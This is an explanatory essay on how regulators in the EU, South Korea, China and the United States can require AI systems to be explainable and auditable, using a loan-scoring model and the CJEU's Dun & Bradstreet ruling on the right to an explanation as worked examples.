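# Requiring AI systems to be explainable and auditable: what regulators can mandate and what evidence they can demand

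## What explainability, auditability, governability and accountability mean

Explainability, auditability, governability and accountability are four properties that lawmakers, standards bodies and government agencies ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Explainability lets a person refused by a bank find out why. Auditability lets an outside examiner test the developer's claims. Governability lets the staff who run a system correct it or turn it off, and accountability means that somebody answers for the damage when it fails. A system can have one of these properties without the others, although policy documents often group them as if one implied the rest. The differences determine what a regulator can demand and what evidence a developer can provide.

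### Two systems, and how developers make them

A bank's simple loan-scoring model might use four inputs, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves applicants whose total passes a threshold. The weights are the model's *parameters*, and a computer sets them through *training*. It compares the model's scores for past loans with who repaid and who defaulted, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the errors stop shrinking. The finished model is just four weights and a threshold, so a loan officer can work out any score by hand and see that each missed payment lowered the applicant's score by, for example, 30 points.

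Developers build a large language model by the same kind of process, on a vastly larger scale. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. The resulting model has billions of parameters, none of which stands for anything as recognisable as a missed payment. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to adapt it to a particular task or manner of answering. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes things like scripts, whose behaviour an engineer can work out by reading them, from trained models, whose behaviour "cannot be inferred from inspection alone". This holds for the language model, though not for the four-weight loan model.

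*Deployment* means putting a model to work for real users. The deployed system combines the model with the company's standing instructions, document search, and filters that block or rewrite answers. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the filters alone can make the system behave quite differently from the model that engineers tested in isolation. One company may pretrain the model, a bank may fine-tune it, and a third company may run the servers.

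### The four definitions

*Explainability* is the degree to which someone can tell people, truthfully and in terms they understand, why a system produced an output. These two requirements can conflict. A full list of a language model's calculations would be true but useless to most people, and a simple sentence about its reasons may be false. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that the right explanation also depends on who is asking. For example, an applicant refused a loan mostly wants to know what to change, while the bank's risk department wants to know how the model weighs debt across all applicants.

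*Auditability* is the property of a system and its records that lets an independent party test claims about the system. An *audit* is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists what somebody must fix before the check begins: the policy, the scope, the records (including who writes them) and the rule for deciding. It also requires that the auditor be able to obtain the records. Suppose a bank claims that no loan officer overrode the scoring model in March without a manager's signature. The policy is the signature rule, the scope is March's applications, and the records are a log that the software writes and the officers cannot edit. The rule for deciding is that a single unsigned override refutes the claim. An auditor with the log could check this claim quickly. The auditor could not test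 the claim "Our model treats applicants fairly" until somebody named the groups to compare, the measure, and the gap that would count as unfair.

*Governability* is the ability of responsible people to supervise, restrict, correct and switch off a system. These are several different abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists ten principles for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or running code. It treats interruptibility, legibility, human oversight and auditability as separate principles. That seems right, because a stop button does little good if nobody is watching, or if the person watching cannot understand what is on the screen.

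*Accountability* means that an identified person or organisation must answer for a system and bear consequences if it fails. Explainability, auditability and governability describe a system and the arrangements around it, but accountability is a relation between people or organisations, so engineers cannot build it into a model. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, quotes a definition by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi in which an agent must justify its conduct to a forum that supervises, asks questions and passes judgment. The agent could be a bank, for example, and the forum a court or a regulator. Accountability is hard to pin down for AI because developers, data suppliers, deployers and users each hold part of the responsibility for a system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that this can leave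 gaps where nobody answers.

### How the properties come apart

A model may have full records even if nobody can explain its outputs. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical case. A bank licenses a language model, fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts and deploys it to answer mortgage questions, while human loan officers keep the final decision. Months later, a customer who followed the model's advice learns from the underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit their income. No one can find the reason for that advice by inspecting the model's billions of parameters. But good records would show which version was running, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues call such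 a record an *audit trail*, which they define as a chronological, tamper-evident log that links technical events to the people who authorised them. In many real deployments, they write, this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

The European Commission's expert group on AI relied on the same separation in its 2019 ethics guidelines. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the group wanted significant decisions explained "to the extent possible", and other measures, such as traceability and auditability, where a black-box model makes explanation impossible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability so that it holds "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", but also counts opacity among the main technical obstacles to auditing AI. The two positions are compatible.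 An audit trail can show what ran and who approved it, but approval records can't show whether the model steered a customer towards the wrong mortgage because of their postcode, since that requires evidence of what caused the model's output.

The loan-scoring model can also fail in the opposite way, by being explainable when nobody is accountable for it. Suppose the contractor that built it has closed, the manager who bought it has left, and nobody at the bank is responsible for checking the weights or fixing bad ones. Every applicant can still learn exactly how the four inputs produced the score. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that the accountability gap in decisions on public benefits does not depend on machine learning. Even where a fixed set of rules decides who is eligible, the agency's explanation to the applicant still has to satisfy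 the statute, and a readable rule can be the wrong rule.

A system can be auditable without being governable, and the clearest example is a language model whose parameters anyone can download. The developer might also release complete training records, which would make the model unusually auditable. But nobody can switch off the copies, and Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of such a release as irreversible, with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily. Conversely, a company may be able to switch off its system but keep no logs for an auditor to check. Accountability can even exist without the other three properties. A law could make a bank pay for every wrongful refusal, whatever the bank knew or recorded, even if it could neither explain nor check its system.

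### Where the vocabulary came from

Part of this vocabulary has a military history. The 2019 *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The US Defense Department (DOD) adopted all five principles in February 2020. "Governable" meant, among other things, the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and the word means much the same today. "Traceable" meant that methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable, so that "relevant personnel" would understand the technology. That is narrower than auditability, because those personnel work for the department and outsiders get no right to test anything.

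The principles took effect through a memorandum, and a later memorandum could change what they meant in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, examined the record in October 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 efforts under the name "Responsible AI". It also describes a January 2026 strategy that redefined Responsible AI as the use of models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required "any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI services. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that 29 of the original plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026, and that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by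 February. GAO could recommend better staffing but had no power to order it.

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public 34 questions about holding AI companies accountable and received more than 1,440 comments. In its report of March 2024, with Goodman as principal author, NTIA borrowed its list of what makes AI trustworthy from the voluntary risk framework of the standards agency NIST. Its own contribution was to treat accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Documentation, disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation feeds liability, regulation and market pressure. According to the report, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed,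 but the recommendation was not binding. In January 2025, as Verma and colleagues recount, a new administration ordered a review of the AI policies it had inherited. The report is now a historical document, but its chain is still useful for finding where a demand fails.

### From a principle to proof

When the chain starts with a law, it has five links: a legal duty, a technical standard that makes the duty measurable, a record or test, an independent check, and a consequence.

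*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses an older example, American employment law, as a model for AI. The duty not to discriminate dates from 1964. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission attached a number to it with the "80% rule", which compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups. If a firm hires 30% of its male applicants and 21% of its female applicants, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, which is below 0.8 and suggests a problem. The hiring data are the record. Courts provide the independent check and treat the ratio as a rule of thumb. The employer may argue that the practice serves a business need, and the worker may reply that another practice would meet the need with less disparity. If the worker wins, the employer pays or changes the practice. The paper adds that workers can hardly ever name such an alternative because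 they lack the information. Their cases then fail for lack of a record, even though the law has both a duty and a number.

For AI, they propose standard measures for each high-risk use, with the results in a public registry. Developers would run the audits themselves to an official specification, so independent checking seems to be the weakest part of the proposal. Existing practice has the same weakness. Many developers publish a *model card*, a short description of what a model does and how it performs. Since the developer writes it, *AIBoMGen* (2026) classes it as a self-declared statement, which becomes evidence only when someone else can verify it.

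The chain also fits a loan-scoring model better than a general-purpose language model. A loan-scoring model has one purpose, so a regulator can pick a measure for it. A general-purpose language model drafts letters, writes software and answers mortgage questions, and a measure that suits one of those uses may be meaningless for the others. For the language model, the difficulty therefore starts at the second link, choosing a measure, before anyone has asked for a record.

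### What "from the ground up" means

Building a system from the ground up for scrutiny means designing its records and controls before training begins, because developers cannot produce some of the evidence later.

An examiner can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare the result with the shipped version, bit for bit. They can't check a large model this way by retraining it, because the chips do calculations in a varying order, and the order affects the answer when computer arithmetic rounds. (In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to ten quadrillion and then subtracting ten quadrillion gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.) These differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure end with different parameters. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that "training provenance cannot be reconstructed after the fact", and that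 the record made during training is the only authoritative account.

*Provenance* here means documented history. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) divides it into data provenance, which tracks data from their origin through every transformation, and model provenance, which covers how developers built, trained and modified the model. The items to record include the criteria for excluding data, with a person and a date attached. Gaps in this history can make it hard to find the models affected by bad data. When the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, nobody could list all the other generators derived from the dataset, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

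Some controls also have to be applied before a model is trained. For models that anyone can download, Bengio and colleagues say that filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. A developer can add a log or an off switch to a hosted service at any time, but cannot filter data that a model has already learned from.

Some evidence can still be produced later, though, so the case for starting early is narrower than the slogan suggests. Steps such as converting file formats normally give the same output every time, so an examiner can repeat them and compare the results. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour years later if that version still exists. It may not. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months on one benchmark, and customers had no earlier version to go back to. If the bank keeps its old loan records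 and its code, retraining the four-weight scoring model should produce the same or nearly the same weights.

Rerunning a model will not show why somebody dropped a data source or who approved a release over an objection. A bank that builds on another company's language model can log its own decisions from the day it chooses that model, but a record of earlier decisions exists only if the developer kept one.

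## How a technical standard becomes a legal requirement

A technical standard is a document in which a standards organisation sets out requirements or test methods agreed by its experts. It isn't binding by itself, so a regulator can't fine a bank just for building a loan-scoring model without reading any standards. A standard gains force when something binding refers to it. A city can name a standard in its tender for a chatbot and reject suppliers who don't meet it. A company can write the standard into a contract and sue a supplier who falls short. A regulator can make it a condition of a licence, and a legislature can refer to it in a statute.

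A standard's legal effect depends on how the law refers to it. A law can require companies to follow the standard, treat following it as evidence that they met a broader duty, or only require them to disclose which standards they use. The EU mostly treats following a standard as evidence, which in practice gives companies a strong reason to follow it even when they don't have to.

### The European route

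The EU has regulated products under its "New Approach" since 1985. Legislators put only "essential requirements" into the law and leave the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer federation BEUC, counts more than 3,600 *harmonised standards* (European standards written to support EU law) over three decades.

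The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies the same method to AI. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, now lists nine of them. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate. General-purpose models have their own chapter. A large language model is therefore not high-risk merely because it is large, but a bank that builds a loan-scoring system on top of one has a high-risk system.

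The process starts with the Act's general requirements for developers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform users, and make human oversight possible. Their systems must also reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". If a bank's model wrongly rejects 4% of reliable borrowers, the bank can't tell from that phrase whether it complies.

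The Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to supply the missing detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers and advisers, but they have no vote and do not draft. The Commission can tell the committee that a draft does not fit the law, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the committee follows the right procedure and the text meets the law's requirements.

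When CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard, the Commission reviews it against a checklist. For example, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies gain a legal advantage from following the standard only after it is cited. For EN 18286, the first AI Act standard, citation came about eleven weeks after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

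After citation, a company that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the law presumes that it meets the matching requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, according to a draft of the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. A bank may still choose another method, but then it has to convince the authorities that the method is good enough. The standard therefore remains formally voluntary, but ignoring it brings extra work and legal risk.

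The last step before sale or use is the *conformity assessment*, the check that the system meets the requirements. For the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently deal only with biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, according to the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Even for these systems, a developer that applies harmonised standards in full may assess its own system, so a new standard can remove the need for an outside check. Products in Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law.

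The bank therefore assesses its own loan-scoring model, signs a declaration and registers the system, without an outsider having to examine the model first. The presumption rests on the bank's statement that it followed the standard, and an authority might not check that statement until later, perhaps after a complaint.

### Missed deadlines and a later start

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

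Meetings were slow, and when about a dozen officials read all the drafts in February 2025, they also found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The Commission had judged the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it uses a different concept of risk, so the committee could not simply adopt it for quality management.

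The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the Act's dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the Official Journal published the Regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July. The duties for Annex III systems, including loan scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

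By October 2026 one harmonised standard was in place and the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, applies to every sector and covers quality management, meaning how an organisation sets up, runs and maintains its procedures for producing AI systems. A bank can now get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but no cited standard yet gives it one for its model's accuracy, logs or human oversight.

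The general-purpose chapter's duties have applied to the large language model's developer since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a standard for those duties. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Whether the delay repaired anything

The case for delay is mostly practical. The amending Regulation cites delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities, and concludes that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. A bank, for example, would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, perhaps in a country with no authority yet in place to ask, and might then have had to redo the work when a standard appeared. The Regulation also mentions the risk that authorities in 27 countries would interpret the same words differently.

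Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems. On that view, the delay does not solve the problem, because the same duties will apply sixteen months later.

People who want the duties enforced have a different reason to be dissatisfied. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the new dates as a backstop. The final law fixes the dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if CEN and CENELEC are late again, the bank will face the duties in December 2027 without finished standards, as it would have in August 2026. The Regulation's preamble tells the Commission to have support ready "in due time", but that does not speed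 up the work of the volunteers and company experts who write the standards.

The delay also exempts more systems from the high-risk requirements, even after those requirements take effect. Most high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the start date have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later start date extends it to systems launched during the extra sixteen months. For example, a bank that puts a new loan-scoring model into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone can use it for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches the same model a month later must meet all of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

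The Regulation did make some repairs. It requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring AI systems after sale, and it lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, order the companies it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them. The delay looks justified on the facts of mid-2026, but whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on standards that do not exist yet.

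### South Korea and China

In South Korea, the government takes the standards committee's role. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening, to manage risks, keep documents, provide for human supervision and, as far as technically possible, plan how to explain results. A presidential decree supplies some of the detail. The science ministry may publish specific measures for the rest and recommend that businesses follow them. A bank unsure whether its model counts as high-impact can ask the ministry to decide.

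This route is quicker, because a ministry can revise a notice without waiting for dozens of experts to agree. It also leaves more to the ministry's judgment. The penalties are light. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements for language models. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rule did not include criteria for a good assessment, but the national cybersecurity standards committee published them in a 2024 technical document. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A separate set of questions tests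 whether the model refuses the requests it should.

The filing requirement gives that document legal force, although it was not formally a compulsory standard. A company must complete the filing to offer its service, and the document calls for the company to submit an assessment made on these terms. China also has formally compulsory standards, which carry the prefix GB, while recommended ones carry GB/T. A GB standard on labelling AI-generated content has applied since September 2025.

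The Chinese example shows that a regulator can find one measure for a general-purpose model if it is willing to decide what matters. In this case, that includes whether an answer violates "core socialist values". A 90% pass rate on that test makes the duty easy to check, but it does not make the system explainable, because it does not show why the model gave any particular answer. People who reject the choice of values will also not think the measure is better because it is precise.

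### The United States and the fight over state laws

In the United States the main AI standard is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. Federal law does not require companies to follow it, but states have begun to refer to such standards in their own laws. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a comparable framework. This protection resembles the European presumption, but it works as a defence after a violation has occurred. California's law on frontier models is less demanding about standards. It requires large developers to publish an account of how they incorporate national and international standards, but lets them choose which ones.

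The federal government disputes the states' right to do this. The dispute is about *pre-emption*, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. NIST's framework cannot pre-empt state law because it is voluntary and so cannot conflict with what a state requires. Pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a binding rule from an agency authorized by Congress to make one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

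President Trump then tried executive action. An order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and attach conditions to some broadband funding. It also called for a legislative proposal for Congress. The order binds federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, which remains binding until Congress displaces it, a valid federal rule overrides it or a court strikes it down. California's frontier law was still in force in November 2026.

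The threat of pre-emption is mostly a planning problem for developers, who have to keep records to meet state duties that a court or Congress might later remove. Waiting may be cheapest, but a company that keeps no training records while it waits for a court ruling may be unable to produce them if the state wins.

### Private authors and public rights

Some choices in a technical standard are value judgments, such as how much unequal treatment to allow. For example, a future standard might let a loan-scoring model reject reliable female borrowers up to a fifth more often than reliable male ones. Under the European route, a committee of two private associations would set that limit.

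Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It complained that the public cannot see the committee's minutes or learn whom its experts work for, and that large companies dominate the work. The committee's code of conduct does forbid participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they share information that is not in the official minutes. The texts can also be expensive. The German standards body DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 for sale from €149.80.

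Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who sits on the committee writing the EU's AI standards. The Observatory found that 55% of 143 committee members represented corporate or consultancy interests and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Some of those independents may be people the Observatory counted as consultants. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

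The Commission defends industry's role in writing standards by arguing that turning a legal phrase into a test takes engineers who build such systems, and that companies are the main users of the result. The EU also gives grants for standards work to groups representing consumers, trade unions, environmental interests and small businesses, and the small-business group leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission must review the final text and can refuse to cite it.

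There is a further reply, which I find stronger than any of these: the presumption covers only the AI Act.

A bank that meets every harmonised standard can still lose a discrimination case, because standards committees cannot change what equality law forbids.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with part of the paywall problem. It treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards at issue in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. But it argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and that it must withhold them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The public therefore gains the right to read a standard only after the figure for unequal rejections has been settled.

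The Commission can refuse a bad standard but cannot rewrite it. The Act lets it issue its own "common specifications" instead, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. With the December 2027 date approaching, a refusal could leave companies without a standard or specifications to follow, which gives the Commission a reason to accept a mediocre standard.

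The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, it nevertheless announced a request for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Parliament and national governments can formally object to a standard that falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The Commission says this procedure opens only after the standard has been cited there, when companies may already be relying on it.

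## Laws that require a decision to be explained

People refused a loan can already demand an explanation, even though the AI Act's standards are still missing. In the EU, they can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers personal data whether or not a company uses AI. A credit law from the 1970s gives people in the United States a similar right.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, and they help judges interpret it but create no rights by themselves. A company could therefore argue it only had to describe its system in general terms. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU)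 settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

### A refusal over €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), a credit assessment company, found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the check. D&B went to court, arguing that it owed her no further information because of a trade secret. It had already sent her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough.

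That decision became final, but D&B gave no further information, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, ruled that D&B had already met its obligation. CK challenged the City's ruling in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to help determine what D&B had to hand over. The expert asked for CK's data, the formula, the value that the formula gave to each item, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. She also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, to check whether D&B's account was accurate.

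There was good reason to check, because the score D&B had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### What the Court required

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in terms the person can understand, even if its system is complicated. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision, and the Court reasoned that they can't do that properly without knowing the reasons for it.

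The Court ruled that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Much of the expert's list would have suited an auditor better than a customer. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) defines as the minimal change in the input that would have led to a different outcome.

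The Court also addressed the mismatch between CK's good score and the phone operator's refusal. If D&B had used a different calculation for the phone operator, it had to explain that calculation, and CK could ask to see the resulting credit profile. The Court did not rule on any particular letter, because it only interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

### One refusal explained three ways

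An invented loan-scoring model shows what the judgment demands. It has two inputs, with income in thousands of euros:

Score = 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment scores 500 + 80 − 30 = 550, so the bank refuses her.

If the bank sent her only the formula, she would not see the pass mark or the values the bank entered for her, so she would not find out if it had wrongly recorded two missed payments. This formula is simple, and an applicant comfortable with arithmetic could learn a lot from it, but the formula alone would probably still fail the Court's test. A formula with hundreds of inputs would certainly fail.

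The bank could instead send a list of reasons, such as "income; missed payments". The applicant would then know which data counted, but not how close she came to approval. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them, so a two-item list probably falls short too.

The third option is a counterfactual: "With an income of €50,000 and no missed payments, you would have scored 600 and we would have approved the loan." This is the kind of answer the Court had in mind, and it is the best of the three. The wording should make clear that the applicant needs both changes, because the higher income alone gives a score of 570 and the clean record alone gives 580.

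It is also only one of many possible counterfactuals. An income of €65,000 with the missed payment still on record also gives 600, which may be more useful to someone who can't undo a missed payment. Asking for the smallest change doesn't settle which counterfactual to send, because someone first has to decide how many euros of income count as much as one missed payment.

For this model, the bank doesn't have to choose what to mention. Approval requires 2 × income − 30 × missed payments to be at least 100. Dividing by two gives a rule short enough to put in a letter, "You need an income of €50,000, plus €15,000 for each missed payment." If the bank also tells the applicant what income and how many missed payments it recorded for her, she knows everything the model did, and I think that would satisfy the judgment. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs has no rule that short, so the bank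 has to choose what to mention.

The bank would have the same duty if it instead asked a large language model to read each application and followed its recommendation. It could run the application again with a higher income and see whether the recommendation changes, which would give it a counterfactual without anyone having to understand the model's billions of parameters. However, the recommendation might also change with the wording of the application, and whether such tests reveal the real cause is a separate question. The bank owes the applicant an explanation because it uses her data to make the decision. A developer that only supplied the model would not normally owe her one, and the bank would not have to explain its use of a model that only drafts newsletters, because that use involves no decision about an applicant.

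### Who gets to see the secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

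A commentary on a consumer-law blog, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), calls this a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation in advance to avoid having to disclose technical details. Both readings seem right. The Court has given the applicant a right to an explanation she can follow, but much of the evidence needed for an audit goes to officials, so she may have to rely on an authority or a court to check whether the explanation is true.

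### Decisions with a person in the loop

The GDPR right clearly applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court read those words broadly. As Arthur Cox explains, an agency's automated score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by having a clerk copy the score onto a form. But if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, the bank can argue that the right does not apply.

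The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 closes this gap for consumer loans. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 18(8) applies whenever the credit assessment merely "involves" automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Górski adds that the Directive does not define "logic", so a lender could read it as anything from a list of data categories to a set of equations.

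The AI Act adds two duties, owed to different people. Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must give the organisation that uses it instructions setting out the system's capabilities and limits, and must design the system so that the organisation can interpret its output. If a software company sells a bank a credit-scoring model that works poorly for self-employed people, the bank should learn this from the instructions. Article 13 does not entitle the loan applicant to any information directly, although the bank may need the developer's information to explain its decision to her.

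Article 86 lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that the organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. If so, Article 86 will matter more to job applicants whom an employer rejected with the help of a CV-ranking system.

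The two articles also start at different times. Article 13 is among the high-risk duties postponed to December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter and began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026.

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. Even an employer who wants to explain a decision may lack the necessary information until the developer has to supply it.

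### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the rule that bars lenders from saying merely that an applicant failed their internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

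*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks strange, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must list it. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

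The two-item list that probably fails in Europe would therefore pass in the United States. The applicant in the invented example would learn that her income and missed payments counted against her, but not what would have led to approval.

The lender also has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. The two can disagree, as some invented averages for the same loan model show:

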